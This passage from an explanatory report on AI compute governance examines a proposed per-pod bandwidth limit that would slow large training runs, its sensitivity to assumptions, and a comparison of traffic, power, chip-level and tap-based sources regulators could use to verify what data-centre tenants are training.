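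- **The limit.** Without it, each pod could process 12,000 tokens per second. Each token's data crosses 15 boundaries between pods on the way forward and 15 on the way back, at about 8 kB per crossing after compression. This adds up to 2.9 GB/s per pod, or 23 times the limit.
- **The router.** Only one pod in 16 holds the part of the model that can use a given result, so random delivery multiplies the traffic by 16.

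The product is about 370, which Lucid Computing rounds down to a penalty of at least 350 times. A run of 10²⁷ operations that would normally take 32,000 accelerators three months would then keep 720,000 accelerators busy for about four years.

Lucid Computing published this design before anyone had built it or tried to defeat it, and the estimate comes from an analysis that the company had an AI research tool carry out. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising the limit to 10 Gbit/s would reduce the penalty to about 35. Even at 1 Gbit/s, the penalty would fall to about 140 if stronger compression and an unusually narrow model design both worked at this scale, which nobody has shown. The factor of 16 depends on auditors controlling which pods share a router, and without that factor the penalty could be as low as 25.

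The penalty also does not apply to a model that fits inside one pod, as Lucid Computing acknowledges. By the earlier estimate, low-communication training of a 671-billion-parameter model would need about 537 MB/s per copy, only about four times the limit. Such a run could still exceed a legal threshold, since existing thresholds count operations rather than parameters.

A bandwidth limit can slow down innocent tenants, though it cannot wrongly flag them as a classifier can. An inference service that sends intermediate results between pods might need 60 Gbit/s for a single machine, and many scientific simulations would exceed the limit too. Web searches and other tools would have to run outside the pods. Lucid Computing expects ordinary inference services to adapt with modest changes but says research and debugging would be much harder.

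The main attraction is that the device is simple. It only needs to count bytes and hold back the excess, so the operator and the regulator could each build one and install the two in a row. The limit holds if either device works. The regulator would still have to make sure that no other cable or wireless link leaves the pod.

### What each source locates, requires and reveals

| Source | What it can locate | What a regulator has to trust | What it reveals about tenants |
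|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint traffic | Groups of machines, with flow records; less with byte counts | The operator's switches and logs | Which machines communicate, and often how a tenant divides its model |
| Facility power meter | A site with a dominant training run | Its own meter, and that all power passes through it | Almost nothing about individual tenants |
| Grid metering | Premises with a suspicious load | The power company and its meters | Electricity use, including that of uninvolved businesses |
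| Chip readings | Individual accelerators that are training | Protected counters, signed readings and secure start-up | How hard each chip works, but no content |
| Boundary taps with re-running | False records of what enters or leaves a site | The taps, the site's physical security and the re-running facility | Only hashes to the regulator; full content to the re-running facility |
| Enforced traffic limits | Nothing; they make some training impractical | The limiting devices, the routers and physical security | Total traffic per pod |

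Chip readings are the obvious addition to flow records for a provider that wants to know what its tenants are doing, because the provider already owns the hardware and the readings help show which groups of machines are training.

A regulator that does not trust the operator can secure a power meter much more easily than thousands of switches, but the meter provides far less detail. Its readings could still help the regulator check the operator's traffic logs. Editing a log does not change how much power the machines draw, so a strong rhythm in the readings would contradict a log that shows idle machines. This check would catch crude falsification, but not a log that replaced one busy workload with another. Parshall suggests similarly comparing the power that reaches a declared site with the power its declared machines use, which would limit how much undeclared computing the site could hide.

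Baker and colleagues want regulators to combine several largely independent sources of evidence, so that an operator would have to defeat all of them. They expect that operators could get around both chip-based and external devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could be ready sooner because they need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a hidden run and how loyal those people are.
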